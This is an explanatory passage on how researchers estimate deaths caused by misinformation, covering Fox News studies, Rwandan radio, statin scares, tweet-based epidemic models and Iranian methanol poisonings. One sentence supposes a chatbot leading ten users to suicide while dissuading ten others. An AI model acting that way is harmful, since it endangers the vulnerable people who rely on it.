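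The size of the estimate is more awkward. On 28 March, the effect was 26% with the natural experiment and 4% without it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that errors in the audience data made the ordinary estimate too low, and that the natural experiment shifted viewing more in counties with older residents. Both explanations are reasonable, but a hidden link between late viewing in Fox areas and COVID-19 deaths would also produce a large gap.

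The statistician Andrew Gelman was unconvinced, and in *Information or Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020) he parodied the first version with an invented study of whether following certain authors on Twitter was deadly, using their book sales as the natural experiment. In the comments, he wrote that readers can doubt such a result without offering a specific alternative explanation, because the burden of proof is on the researchers, and that only replication by others could settle the matter. One commenter objected that the Fox study had no data on which viewers caught the virus. Another replied that this mattered less for an infectious disease, since a careless viewer can infect people who never watch Fox, and county deaths include those people while a study of viewers alone would miss them.

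Another criticism in the parody is that such comparisons have no baseline. The estimate compares Hannity with Carlson, so the same figure could mean that Hannity caused deaths, that Carlson prevented them, or both. The survey suggests both, since the two audiences differed from other Fox viewers by similar amounts in opposite directions.

Without a baseline, it is also unclear how many of the deaths were due to misinformation. The study measures the effect of the whole difference in coverage, including Hannity's silence, and a host who did not mention the virus was making no claim about it. For much of February, playing down the threat did not contradict the evidence. Even Anthony Fauci, one of the US government's leading infectious disease experts, suggested then that the virus would probably be contained. By March, playing it down was much harder to defend. Bursztyn and colleagues removed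 the word "misinformation" from the title when they published the final version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2023.

### Channel numbers and vaccination

Cable channel numbers provide another natural experiment. Cable companies give Fox News different numbers in different places, and people who flick through the channels tend to spend more time on those with low numbers. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Fox News on health behavior during COVID-19*, used this variation to estimate the channel's effect early in the pandemic. Where the number led to more Fox News viewing, people stayed at home less and bought fewer masks, hand sanitisers and cleaning products.

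Pinna, Picard and Goessmann (2022), in *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, applied the same method to vaccination records from about 2,750 counties. They found no effect in the early months of the campaign. In May and June 2021, however, each extra weekly hour of Fox News per household reduced the number of people completing vaccination each week by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 residents. The effect was confined to people under 65.

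Over eight weeks, these numbers add up to 3 to 6 missed vaccinations per 100 residents for one weekly hour of viewing. The average household watched a little over three hours a week, so if the effect were the same for every hour and every viewer, Fox News would have prevented or delayed vaccination for 9 to 20 of every 100 people. An average effect that large is hard to believe, because the fully vaccinated share of the US population rose by only about 16 percentage points in those two months.

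One possible reason is that channel numbers have only a modest influence on viewing. Statisticians measure the strength of such a link with an F-statistic, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least 10. It was 13.9 for Fox News, which is just acceptable, but only 4.5 for MSNBC and 2.5 for CNN, so the lack of a significant effect for those two channels is weak evidence that they had none.

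Channel numbers also change slowly. A household that has had Fox News on a low number for years may have picked up attitudes from it before the pandemic, including a general distrust of scientists, so the estimate could reflect years of viewing rather than what the channel broadcast about vaccines in 2021. Pinna and colleagues adjusted for how counties had voted, which deals with part of this problem. They also found no effect of Fox viewing on flu vaccination before the pandemic, and took this as evidence that the COVID-19 coverage was responsible. But the margin of error on the flu estimates was about 15 percentage points in either direction, so they don't rule out a large effect.

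Pinna and colleagues did not estimate deaths, and using the average death rate of unvaccinated adults to do so would overstate the toll among people under 65. Their result cannot be inferred from the Hannity study, or vice versa, because Carlson, who had warned about the virus in early 2020, was one of the most prominent vaccine sceptics a year later.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

The best-known natural experiment on media and violence relies on Rwanda's hills, which blocked radio signals to some villages. During the 1994 genocide, the radio station RTLM encouraged its listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) used the terrain to calculate which villages could receive the station, then compared how many people were prosecuted for the violence in villages with good and poor reception. It attributed about 51,000 perpetrators,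 or roughly 10% of all participants, to the broadcasts.

A hill can also affect how rich a village is and how easily a militia can reach it. Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for features such as altitude and distance to roads, and compared places that differed in reception but were otherwise similar. As with any natural experiment, readers have to judge whether those adjustments were enough.

He also found that the broadcasts increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Such spillovers complicate the simple formula. If a broadcast in one village leads to killings in a neighbouring village without reception, comparing the two understates the harm the station caused, because the second village no longer shows what would have happened without the station. Infections that spread between counties cause the same problem in studies of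 COVID-19.

The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued against a large role for radio in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). The perpetrators he interviewed mostly described being recruited or pressured face to face. Their accounts can be consistent with the later estimate, because if radio accounted for 10% of participants, the other 90% would have taken part without it. People recruited by a neighbour may also not have known that the neighbour had been listening to RTLM. Gordon Danning raises a more basic objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), where he questions whether knowing where a signal was available is a good guide to who was actually listening.

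The 10% figure is a share of the people prosecuted, and it would equal the share of deaths only if the perpetrators influenced by the radio killed as many people, on average, as the others did. The case still shows that researchers can estimate the effect of incitement on violence when they have local records of both. It is a poor guide to the effect of scattered online posts, because RTLM was a single station that called openly for murder while the government was organising the killing.

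### The people whom the accident moved

A natural experiment measures the effect on people whose exposure depended on an accident, such as a channel's number. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 20 watch Fox News whatever its channel number, 70 never watch it, and 10 watch it only if the number is low. Comparing this town when the number is low with a similar town where it is high shows the channel's effect on those 10 people. The 20 regular viewers watch in both towns, so they do not affect the difference.

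Suppose the channel persuades 1 of the 10 casual viewers to refuse a vaccine. To estimate the channel's total effect in the town with the low number, we also need to know how it affects the devoted viewers.

| Effect on the 20 devoted viewers | Refusals due to the channel |
|---|---|
| None, because they would have refused or accepted anyway | 1 |
| The same as on casual viewers | 3 |
| Twice as large | 5 |

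The comparison between the towns gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Devoted viewers see far more of the channel and trust it more, which suggests a larger effect, but they may also have chosen it because they already agreed with it, which suggests a smaller one. Pinna and colleagues acknowledge that casual channel surfers may differ from the general population.

This limits what a natural experiment can contribute to a national death toll. The estimate applies almost directly to a policy, such as moving a channel to a higher number, that would affect the same sort of people as the accident did. But a claim about all the deaths that a channel caused is mostly about its regular audience, and the experiment provides no observations of that audience under different conditions.

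### Before and after the statin scares

When a news story reaches a whole country at once, no unexposed region remains for comparison. Researchers can instead compare outcomes after the story with those expected from earlier trends, a design called an interrupted time series. The main risk is that something else changed at about the same time. The same design can be used when a company changes a chatbot on a known date.

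In 2012 and 2013, medical articles misleadingly claimed that statins cause side effects in about a fifth of the patients who take them to prevent heart attacks and strokes. The resulting public dispute received heavy media coverage in the United Kingdom from October 2013 to March 2014. In *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (2016), Matthews, Herrett and colleagues examined general practice records from January 2011 to March 2015. For a while after the coverage, patients already taking statins were more likely to stop, but patients newly identified as being at high risk were no less likely to start.

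That second result may give too favourable an impression, because doctors also recorded fewer risk scores after the coverage. A count of treatment starters among assessed patients would miss anyone who avoided the assessment.

*Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, a meta-analysis of statin trials, summarises the consequences that Matthews and colleagues inferred. Stopping statins became about 10% more common, and more than 200,000 patients stopped. This could have led to between 2,000 and 6,000 avoidable cardiovascular events, or 1 to 3 for every 100 patients who stopped, depending on how many resumed treatment. Matthews and colleagues estimated these events from the number of patients who stopped and the protection that statins provide, rather than counting them.

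If the 200,000 are the patients who stopped because of the coverage, a 10% increase implies that about 2 million others stopped in the same six months for ordinary reasons. Many of them must have stopped only briefly, for example because they were late renewing a prescription. The same may be true of the patients who stopped because of the coverage, which would make the lower end of the range more plausible. In early 2014, the UK's guideline body also proposed that doctors offer statins to many more people, which was part of the dispute. Patients may have been reacting to that proposal as well as to the claims about side effects.

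Nielsen and Nordestgaard (2016) followed nearly 675,000 people in Denmark who took statins, and measured heart attacks and deaths as well as whether people stopped taking the drugs. More people stopped early when there were more negative news stories about statins, and fewer did when there were more positive ones. People who stopped early had a higher risk of heart attack and of death from cardiovascular disease.

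This links news stories to deaths only indirectly, by combining two associations: one between news and stopping treatment, and one between stopping and death. The second is open to a bias like the healthy vaccinee effect, since very ill patients often stop taking preventive drugs. *The Statin Paradox*, a review of research on why people stop, reports that the risk of death after stopping was 1.15 to 4.65 times as high as among other patients. Under the formula 1 − 1/*RR*, stopping would account for 13% of the deaths among people who stopped if the ratio is 1.15, and 78% if it is 4.65. Some of this variation is real, because stopping is more dangerous soon after a heart attack or stroke. But people who stop because of a newspaper article are probably healthier than people who stop because they are dying, so the higher ratios are especially unreliable for estimating the effect of a news scare.

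### Official and celebrity claims in 2025

On 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women at a White House briefing to avoid acetaminophen, the painkiller sold as Tylenol, saying it would increase their babies' risk of autism. Officials at the briefing also promoted leucovorin, a drug related to folic acid, as a treatment for autism. The evidence supported neither claim. Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett used electronic health records to compare prescribing in the eleven weeks after the briefing with earlier trends.

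After a White House briefing, acetaminophen orders for pregnant women in emergency departments were 10% below the expected level, according to HealthDay's *Reduction in acetaminophen orders in ED after White House briefing* (2026). The shortfall was 22.5 orders per 1,000 visits, or about 2,000 orders across the 88,857 visits in the data. New leucovorin prescriptions for children rose by 71%, or 17.5 per 100,000 visits, which is about 1,500 extra prescriptions across 8.6 million visits.

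The design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison alone because it includes groups that the warning should not have affected. epocrates' *White House autism stance tied to acetaminophen, leucovorin prescribing shifts* (2026) reports that acetaminophen orders for non-pregnant women did not change significantly, nor did orders of opioids or intravenous fluids for pregnant women. A shortage of acetaminophen or a general change in hospital practice would probably have changed at least one of these kinds of order. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that the study does not prove that the briefing caused the changes, but it is hard to think of another cause that began in the same week and affected only pregnant women.

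The duration of the effect is less certain. *Acetaminophen use dropped among pregnant women in ERs after White House claim* (Neporent and Cobern, 2026) reports that orders fell to 20% below the expected level in the third week and were almost back to normal by early December. But acetaminophen use usually rises in late autumn, and the researchers did not adjust for the season. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore be seasonal, and the briefing may still have been reducing orders.

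The estimated 10% fall combines the effects of the claim made at the briefing and the corrections that followed. Medical organisations rejected the claim about acetaminophen, and CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol* describes a written announcement from the Food and Drug Administration that substantially corrected what officials had said. Without these corrections, the fall might have been larger.

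The study does not estimate harm, because it did not follow the women's health or include acetaminophen bought without a prescription, which is how most people get it. Untreated fever can be dangerous in pregnancy. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of the 2,000 women had a fever, how many took the drug at home or used something riskier, and what happened to their pregnancies. The records also do not show whether patients refused the drug or doctors stopped offering it.

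An even larger relative change followed a claim by the actor Mel Gibson, who said on Joe Rogan's podcast on 9 January 2025 that three friends with advanced cancer had recovered after taking ivermectin and fenbendazole, two antiparasitic drugs. No clinical trial has shown that these drugs work against cancer. Researchers used the records of 68 million patients to compare prescriptions from January to July 2025 with those from the same months of 2024. Prescriptions that combined ivermectin with a drug of the same type as fenbendazole rose to 1.97 times the 2024 rate overall and 2.63 times among people with cancer, according to AJMC (2026).

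A comparison with the previous year is weaker evidence than the weekly data on acetaminophen. If interest in ivermectin as a cancer treatment was already growing in late 2024, the comparison attributes that growth to the podcast. The larger rise among cancer patients is consistent with both an effect of Gibson's claims and a trend that began before the podcast.

Any deaths would come mainly from patients who gave up an effective treatment. UCLA Health's *Ivermectin prescriptions more than doubled after a celebrity endorsed it* lists whether patients did this among the questions that the study leaves unanswered. Prescription counts don't distinguish patients who took ivermectin alongside chemotherapy from those who took it instead, although only the second group lost a treatment that might have saved their lives.

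## Fitting epidemic models to social media data

Antivaccine tweets circulated throughout the United States, and no natural experiment separated the people who saw them from those who didn't. Researchers can still look for an effect by building an epidemic model in which exposure to the tweets makes people less willing to get vaccinated, then adjusting the strength of that effect until the model matches county records. Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden did this for February to August 2021. The first version of their paper attributed about 750,000 vaccine refusals and 430 deaths to the tweets, but the published version, *Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths*, attributes about 14,000 refusals and 8 deaths to them.

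### Adding hesitancy to an epidemic model

A compartmental model divides a population into groups, called compartments, and uses equations to calculate how many people move between them each day. In the simplest version, everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered. Suppose a town has 900 susceptible people and 100 infected people, and each infected person would infect 0.3 others a day if everyone they met were susceptible. Only 90% of the town is susceptible, so the 100 infected people infect 27 others on the first day. As people recover and become immune, fewer people are left to infect, and the epidemic eventually shrinks.

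Bollenbacher and colleagues added a compartment for vaccinated people and a variable, α, for the share of people unwilling to get vaccinated. Two equations connect vaccination to the tweets:

New vaccinations per day = ν × *S* × (1 − α)

Daily change in α = (γₚ + γₑ × *E*) × (1 − α)

Here *S* is the number of susceptible people, and ν is the share of willing susceptible people who get vaccinated each day. *E* is a county's exposure to antivaccine tweets, γₑ is the strength of the tweets' effect, and γₚ covers changes in willingness that would happen without the tweets. Suppose 80% of a county is willing, γₚ is zero and γₑ × *E* is 0.001. Then 0.1% of the willing people become unwilling each day, and α rises from 20% to 20.08% on the first day.

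The researchers estimated γₑ using Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of values for each unknown and gives more weight to those that make the recorded cases and vaccinations more likely. They centred the starting range for γₑ on zero to avoid favouring an effect in either direction. They had enough data for 1,319 counties, none of them in Texas, but used only 400, chosen at random, and only every eighth day of data, because their software had trouble processing more. Different random samples of counties gave consistent results.

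### What counts as exposure

The exposure measure depends on how many antivaccine tweets people posted in each place on each day. To count them, the researchers trained a language model to sort tweets into "antivaccine" and "other", and applied it to tweets about COVID-19 vaccines that they could trace to US counties. Because the data consisted mainly of each tweet's text, time and location, *E* is an estimate of how much antivaccine content people in a county were likely to see, whereas the Facebook study had counts of actual views.

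On a random sample of 900 tweets, the classifier agreed with human labels 94% of the time. That figure is high partly because most tweets about vaccines were not antivaccine. The F1 score, which leaves out tweets correctly labelled "other", was 0.74 out of 1. If the classifier made both kinds of error equally often, these two scores imply that about one tweet in nine was antivaccine, so labelling every tweet "other" would have been right almost 90% of the time. The classifier would have missed about a quarter of the antivaccine tweets, and about a quarter of the tweets it flagged would have been something else.

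The human labels recorded a tweet's attitude to the vaccines, which is only loosely related to its accuracy. A tweet counted as antivaccine if it expressed the belief that the vaccines were bad, ineffective, harmful or not really vaccines. This includes tweets that simply called them bad, an opinion that a fact-checker would have trouble rating. An accurate news story that frightened people, like the *Chicago Tribune*'s, would usually not count unless the person sharing it added such a comment. The study's category is therefore broader than the flagged links on Facebook, in that it includes opinions, but narrower than all vaccine-sceptical content.

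### From 750,000 refusals to 14,000

Both versions convert refusals into deaths at the same rate. The researchers estimated an unvaccinated person's risk from national death counts, assuming vaccination prevents 94% of deaths. Suppose 10 people in every 100,000 die at a time when half the population is vaccinated. Vaccinated people have 6% of the risk of unvaccinated people, so the risk for the unvaccinated is 10 / (0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5), or about 19 per 100,000. Adding up such daily estimates over the whole period gave 57 deaths and 3,870 cases per 100,000 unvaccinated people.

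At 57 deaths per 100,000 refusals, 750,000 refusals lead to about 430 deaths, and 14,000 lead to 8. The 54-fold difference therefore comes entirely from the step from exposure to refusal, which the study set out to measure. The published paper's abstract gives the new totals without explaining the change.

The equations in the early version suggest one possible explanation. Bollenbacher and colleagues calculated the number of refusals in two ways. First, they estimated how much each day's exposure reduced vaccinations on the following day, and added up these reductions to get 750,000. Second, they ran the model with all exposure set to zero and compared the result with the real data to get 980,000. They took the similarity of the two numbers as support for the first method.

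The two numbers should be very different, though. In the model, the effect of exposure does not wear off, so a person who becomes unwilling in March is still unwilling in May. The first method counts only the vaccinations lost on the next day. Suppose 0.5% of willing people get vaccinated each day and the tweets make 1,000 of them unwilling. The first method counts 5 lost vaccinations. But over the next 96 days, half the study period, about 380 of the 1,000 would have got vaccinated. The second method should therefore give a total more than 70 times as high.

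The 750,000 also looks implausible as a count of next-day losses. At a vaccination rate of 0.5% a day, the tweets would have had to make 150 million people unwilling to get vaccinated. Causing 14,000 next-day losses would have required making 2.8 million people unwilling. Roughly 1 million of them would otherwise have got vaccinated by August, which is close to the 980,000 from the simulation.

The published 14,000 may therefore be a corrected result of the first method, which leaves out most of the effect that the model predicts. If so, the model's full total would be nearer to a million refusals and 560 deaths. Alternatively, the revised analysis may have found a much weaker link between exposure and hesitancy, and 14,000 may be the full effect. Because either explanation could be right, the figure of 8 deaths is weak evidence that the tweets did little harm.

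### Did the tweets cause the refusals?

The published abstract describes the result as observational evidence of a causal relationship. The model accounts for several other explanations. Each county has its own starting level of hesitancy, so reluctance that existed before February does not count as an effect of the tweets. Vaccination and transmission rates can change nationwide every few weeks to account for growing vaccine supply and new variants. The researchers also allowed for reverse causation by comparing the effects of different levels of exposure at the same prior level of hesitancy.

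The estimate of γₑ then depends on whether hesitancy grew faster in counties with more exposure. Anything else that made it grow faster in those counties could be mistaken for an effect of the tweets. For example, two counties might each have 20% of people unwilling to be vaccinated in February. If politicians and radio hosts in one of them turn against the vaccines in April, residents might tweet about this and vaccinations might stall. The model would attribute the stall to the tweets, even if the tweets only repeated what everyone in the county had already heard. Adjusting for the starting level of hesitancy would not help, because it was the same in both counties.

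Politics is a plausible confounder of this kind. *Vaccination, politics and COVID-19 impacts*, an analysis of 3,112 counties over almost the same months, includes the vote for Donald Trump, education, race and poverty among the factors expected to predict cases and deaths. The tweets model has no separate term for any of these. Television is another plausible confounder. *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* found that the unvaccinated share rose with Fox News viewership in the vast majority of counties, while the association with low-credibility tweets was not significant. That study measured links to low-credibility websites rather than antivaccine opinions, so it does not refute the tweets paper, but it gives reason for caution about a model without terms for television or politics.

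Bollenbacher and colleagues also checked their result by shuffling exposure among counties at random and by comparing networks. If the effect disappears after shuffling, the original result is unlikely to be a coincidence. But an effect of local politics would disappear too, because shuffling also breaks the link between exposure and politics. Comparing networks can show whether hesitancy follows the connections through which tweets spread. However, people with such connections often share political views, so hesitancy could follow the same paths even if the tweets had no influence.

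### Infections passed on to others

The published paper gives its totals as "at least" 545 cases and 8 deaths. The calculation multiplies the number of refusals by an unvaccinated person's own risk, so it leaves out anyone that person infects. The Canadian model also leaves out these infections.

DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, divide the population into misinformed people, who take few precautions, and everyone else. The supplement to their 2024 preprint gives a simplified version of the model in which anyone can catch the virus from anyone:

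New infections among misinformed people = β₁ × *S*₁ × (*I*₁ + *I*₂)

New infections among everyone else = β₂ × *S*₂ × (*I*₁ + *I*₂)

*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the susceptible people in each group, *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the infected people, and β₁ is larger than β₂ because misinformed people catch the virus more easily. Both equations contain the sum of *I*₁ and *I*₂, so extra infections among misinformed people raise the risk for everyone.

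A hypothetical population of 1,000 shows how much this can matter. At the start of the epidemic, each infected person infects 1.25 others on average. Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 people are misinformed and twice as likely to catch the virus from an infected contact. The results in the middle column include only the increase in their own risk, and those in the last column come from the full equations.

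| People infected by the end | Nobody misinformed | 200 misinformed, own risk only | 200 misinformed, with onward transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 200 | 74 | 121 | 148 |
| Among the other 800 | 297 | 297 | 394 |
| Total | 371 | 418 | 542 |

Misinformation causes 47 extra infections without onward transmission and 171 with it. Of those 171, 97 are among people who did not believe the misinformation. A study that compared misinformed people with their neighbours would miss those 97 infections and underestimate the effect on the misinformed, because their neighbours' risk had risen too.

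The increase is much smaller for a more contagious disease. If each infected person initially infects three others, 941 of the 1,000 catch the virus even when nobody is misinformed, and 200 misinformed people add only 13 infections. Misinformation has a larger effect near the threshold at which an epidemic can sustain itself. If each infected person infects 0.9 others, the outbreak dies out, but 200 people with twice the risk would raise the average to 1.08, enough for it to spread. *Misinformation can prevent the suppression of epidemics* (Sontag, Rogers and Yates, 2022) reports a similar threshold in a model of trusting and distrusting people. Protective behaviour suppresses the epidemic on one side of that threshold and only slows it on the other.

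The effect also depends on who meets whom. DeVerna and colleagues found that when misinformed people mix mainly with one another, everyone else is better protected, though infections among the misinformed may rise. Therefore, no single multiplier can convert a count that leaves out transmission, such as the 8 deaths, into a full total.

### Scenarios that assume the effect

DeVerna and colleagues also ran a much more detailed simulation, with about 20 million simulated people representing a tenth of the population of 341 US counties. They used mobile phone data to estimate how often people from different counties met, and Twitter data to decide who was misinformed. Anyone who had shared a link to a low-credibility news source counted as misinformed from the start. Other users became misinformed if they had retweeted enough misinformed accounts, with the threshold set at one account in the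 worst case and 20 in the resilient population.

In the worst case, six times as many people are infected at the peak as in the resilient population, an extra 9% of the population, and the peak comes about two weeks earlier. Over the whole epidemic, an extra 14% of the population catches the virus, a 32% relative increase. This implies that about 58% of people are infected in the worst case and 44% in the resilient population. Applied to the whole United States, the difference is nearly 47 million people.

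The published paper by Bollenbacher and colleagues attributes 545 extra cases to antivaccine tweets. DeVerna and colleagues used the same collection of vaccine tweets, but their figure is more than 80,000 times as large. The studies address different questions. Bollenbacher and colleagues used vaccination records to estimate how strongly people had responded to the tweets. DeVerna and colleagues chose the strength of the response themselves and calculated its consequences. They state that their model assumes a causal link between misinformation and risky behaviour.

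The model's assumptions are deliberately extreme. A misinformed person is certain to catch the virus from an infected contact, while anyone else has a 1% chance. In the worst case, one exposure to misinformation turns a cautious person into someone who takes no precautions, whereas in the Facebook experiments a false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points. The resilient population still includes everyone who shared a low-credibility link, so it is not free of misinformation. The 47 million figure is the difference in infections between a very gullible population and a resilient one, not a count of infections attributable to misinformation.

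DeVerna and colleagues describe their result of 47 million extra infections as an upper bound. The actual number should be lower if real people are more resilient than the worst case assumes and the rest of the model is right. This is useful for a health agency that wants to know how bad things could get. But the model covers only one wave of infection and one social media platform, so several waves, or false claims on television, could push the true number above the bound.

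Other assumptions could lower the estimate. With 25 contacts, a five-day infection and a 1% chance of transmission, each infected person in a cautious population initially infects 1.25 others. The hypothetical example above used the same value, at which misinformation can make a large difference. If the chance were 3%, the number would be 3.75, and nearly everyone would probably catch the virus in both scenarios. The researchers describe their values as "somewhat arbitrary".

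If 0.5% of infected people died, the scenario's 47 million extra infections would mean 235,000 deaths. That is almost exactly KFF's figure for deaths that vaccination could have prevented, but the match would be a coincidence, because nothing in the simulation depends on how many Americans died.

An older simulation shows even more clearly that the size of misinformation's effect can be an input to the model. Brainard and Hunter (2020), in *Misinformation making a disease outbreak worse*, simulated outbreaks of norovirus, influenza and monkeypox among 1,600 agents who move around, infect one another and share good and bad health advice. At first, each agent takes effective precautions about half the time. Good advice makes an agent more careful, and bad advice makes it less careful by the same amount. Equal amounts of good and bad advice enter the simulation, but bad advice spreads further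 because agents share it more readily.

The researchers adjusted the strength of this effect until each person infected with norovirus or influenza passed the disease on to 40% more people than before, rather than estimating it from data. This required each piece of advice to change precautions by 1.9 percentage points for norovirus and 1.05 for influenza. They write that they chose the 40% "for convenience". Because the 40% is a starting assumption, the study is not evidence that misinformation makes outbreaks 40% worse.

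In the simulation, such an increase raised the share of agents who caught influenza from 59% to 83%, a relative increase of 40%. For norovirus, the share rose from 79% to 92%, a relative increase of only 17%, because most agents caught it anyway. Monkeypox remained rare, rising from 1.3% to 2.2%.

Brainard and Hunter were mainly interested in countermeasures. Reducing bad advice from 50% to about 40% of the advice in circulation cancelled out its effect on all three diseases, as did making 20% to 25% of agents immune to it. They warn that the results may be similar across diseases because the models share a design, and that nobody has tested the models in the real world. The thresholds also depend on the 40% chosen for how much bad advice changes behaviour, so a regulator would need to measure that change before using the thresholds as targets.

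Simulations like these can help researchers decide what to measure. In the Ebola simulations in *Assessing the impact of misinformation during the spread of infectious diseases*, the effect of information on the epidemic depends strongly on how long the information stays relevant in the community. Duration also matters for the antivaccine tweets. The next-day calculation roughly captures the effect of a tweet that puts someone off vaccination for a day, but the toll could be dozens of times higher if the tweet puts them off for months. County vaccination records alone may not be enough to distinguish these cases.

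## Judging single deaths and counting reported cases

An investigator who looks into a single death can sometimes find out what the person read and why they stayed away from a clinic. Researchers can then collect and count such cases. Vaccination records for a whole county cannot show what any one resident read or why they avoided a clinic.

### Linking one death to one message

*COVID-19–Related Infodemic and Its Impact on Public Health* (Islam, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) mentions 12 people in India, five of them children, who fell ill after drinking a liquor made from the seeds of datura, a poisonous plant. They had reportedly watched a video on social media claiming that the seeds gave immunity to COVID-19. The link is convincing because their behaviour closely matched the advice, and because few people would give datura to children without being told it was good for them. The evidence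 is weakest on what the victims watched and when, which comes from a newspaper report.

In any such case, an investigator asks whether the person saw the message before deciding what to do, whether a record confirms this, whether the person then followed its advice, and whether they had another reason that would have been enough on its own.

Vaccine refusal is much harder to judge. Suppose a man shared a post against the COVID-19 vaccines in June 2021, stayed unvaccinated and died of the disease in September. The post is good evidence that he had seen the claim, but he may already have decided against the vaccine. Even if the post changed his mind, the vaccine might not have saved him. At the 91% effectiveness KFF used for 2021, about 9 in 100 such deaths would have happened despite vaccination.

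### The probability of causation

When these details are missing, a relative risk can give a rough answer. Suppose people who never met a false claim die at a rate of *r*, and similar people who did meet it die at a rate of *RR* × *r*. Without the claim, the second group would also have died at a rate of *r*, so its excess is (*RR* − 1) × *r*. Dividing the excess by the group's actual death rate gives the probability that the claim caused the death of any one of its members who died:

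Probability of causation = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*

This equals 1 − 1/*RR*, the formula that KFF and others used for whole populations. A relative risk of 3 gives a probability of 67%, a relative risk of 2 gives 50%, and the 1.11 in the retracted hydroxychloroquine paper gives 10%.

Civil courts in the United States and England generally ask whether the defendant more probably than not caused the harm. The formula gives more than 50% when the relative risk is above 2, so courts often look for a doubled risk when the evidence is purely statistical. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a US appeals court applied this test to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that families blamed for birth defects.

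The formula can understate causation because, like the attributable fraction that Levine warned about, it counts only excess deaths. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people who believed a false claim die within a year, compared with 20 of 1,000 similar people who never heard it. The relative risk is 1.5, and the formula gives 33%, or 10 of the 30 deaths. If the claim also hastened the deaths of 10 believers who would have died later that year anyway, it contributed to 20 of the 30 deaths, or 67%, but a court that required a doubled risk would dismiss all 30 cases because the relative risk is only 1.5.

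The same thing happens when an exposure harms some people and protects others. If a chatbot led ten users to suicide and dissuaded ten others, the death rate would not change, so the relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give a probability of zero, even though the chatbot had caused ten deaths.

Confounding can bias the result in the other direction. The formula also gives an average for everyone exposed, which is too high for someone who saw a claim and ignored it and too low for someone who followed it exactly. Evidence about the individual is therefore valuable even when there is a good estimate of the relative risk, and no such estimate exists for most online messages.

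### The methanol poisonings in Iran

In early 2020 a rumour spread in Iran that drinking alcohol could prevent or cure COVID-19. Legal alcohol is hard to get there, and bootleg drinks sometimes contain poisonous methanol. *Double trouble* (Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues, 2020) compares two official counts of methanol poisonings between 23 February and 2 May. The health ministry recorded 5,876 hospital patients, of whom 534 died. The Legal Medicine Organization, which certifies unnatural deaths, registered 800 deaths in and outside hospitals.

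The organisation's count is probably the better of the two, but it is incomplete. It registered 88 deaths in total in Khuzestan province, while the ministry counted 93 in hospitals alone. One possible reason is that poisoned patients who also had COVID-19 were not sent for autopsy, as Mahdavi, Zamani and colleagues (2022) note in *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality*.

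Neither count recorded why people drank. Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues wrote that false claims had "seemingly triggered" the outbreak, but that their data did not show how many people had drunk for pleasure and how many to protect themselves. Two years later, Mahdavi and colleagues, a team that included the same researchers, published the reasons given for 795 adults at 13 hospitals.

| Reason for drinking | Patients |
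|---|---|
| Recreation | 653 (82%) |
| Accident | 28 (4%) |
| To prevent or cure COVID-19 | 25 (3%) |
| Unknown | 89 (11%) |

Iranian law forbids Muslims to drink alcohol, so most patients had a reason to hide recreational drinking, and the 82% figure for it is probably not too high. But a patient who drank for pleasure and also hoped for some protection would be counted under only one motive.

If people who drank to combat COVID-19 made up the same share of the 800 deaths as of the sample, where there were 25 of them, about 25 deaths would be due to people following the false advice. If the 89 patients whose reasons are unknown had also followed it, the number would be about 115. Even that could be too low, because most of the patients who died had arrived deeply unconscious and could not answer questions, so in principle most of the 84 deaths in the sample could be among those 89 patients.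 The sample also left out Fars, the province with the second-highest number of registered deaths.

The false cure may also have killed people who never believed it, such as someone who bought alcohol for a party. According to local news reports cited by Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues, the rumour raised demand for alcohol, and bootleggers responded by bleaching industrial alcohol and selling it as ordinary alcohol.

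However, demand also rose because health agencies had correctly recommended alcohol-based hand sanitiser. *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* describes how sanitiser then became scarce, people bought ethanol as a disinfectant instead, and some sellers passed off methanol as ethanol. To estimate how many deaths the rumour caused indirectly, researchers would need to know how much of the extra demand came from people who wanted to drink the alcohol rather than clean their hands with it.

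Iran also had methanol outbreaks before the pandemic, including one in 2018 with 768 patients and 96 deaths in 21 provinces. The 2020 outbreak killed about 700 more people, which suggests that the pandemic made a large difference. But the sanitiser shortage contributed to that difference, and possibly so did poisoned people staying away from hospitals because they feared infection. Hand sanitiser had played no part in the earlier outbreaks, and in 2020 only 8% of the patients in the sample had been poisoned by sanitiser or industrial alcohol. The other 92% had drunk adulterated alcoholic drinks, as people had in earlier years.

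### How the Iranian deaths became a global toll

The figure of 800 deaths became famous through a study by Islam and colleagues of 2,311 reports of rumours, stigma and conspiracy theories from 87 countries. The study was not designed to count deaths, but Islam and colleagues wrote in their discussion section that about 800 people had died after drinking methanol as a cure, "following this misinformation". One of their sources, the paper by Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues, had not established why people drank the methanol.

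Journalists then turned the Iranian figure into a worldwide one. The BBC's *'Hundreds dead' because of Covid-19 misinformation* originally reported that at least 800 people had died around the world in the first three months of 2020. A day later the BBC changed "died" to "may have died", according to News Sniffer's record of changes to the article. The article warned that Iranian data were difficult to verify. The BBC appears to have taken the three months from the period in which Islam and colleagues collected rumours, which ended on 5 April, but the count of deaths ran until 2 May. The BBC also blamed false information on social media for the hospital admissions, though the Iranian counts did not record where anyone had heard the rumour.

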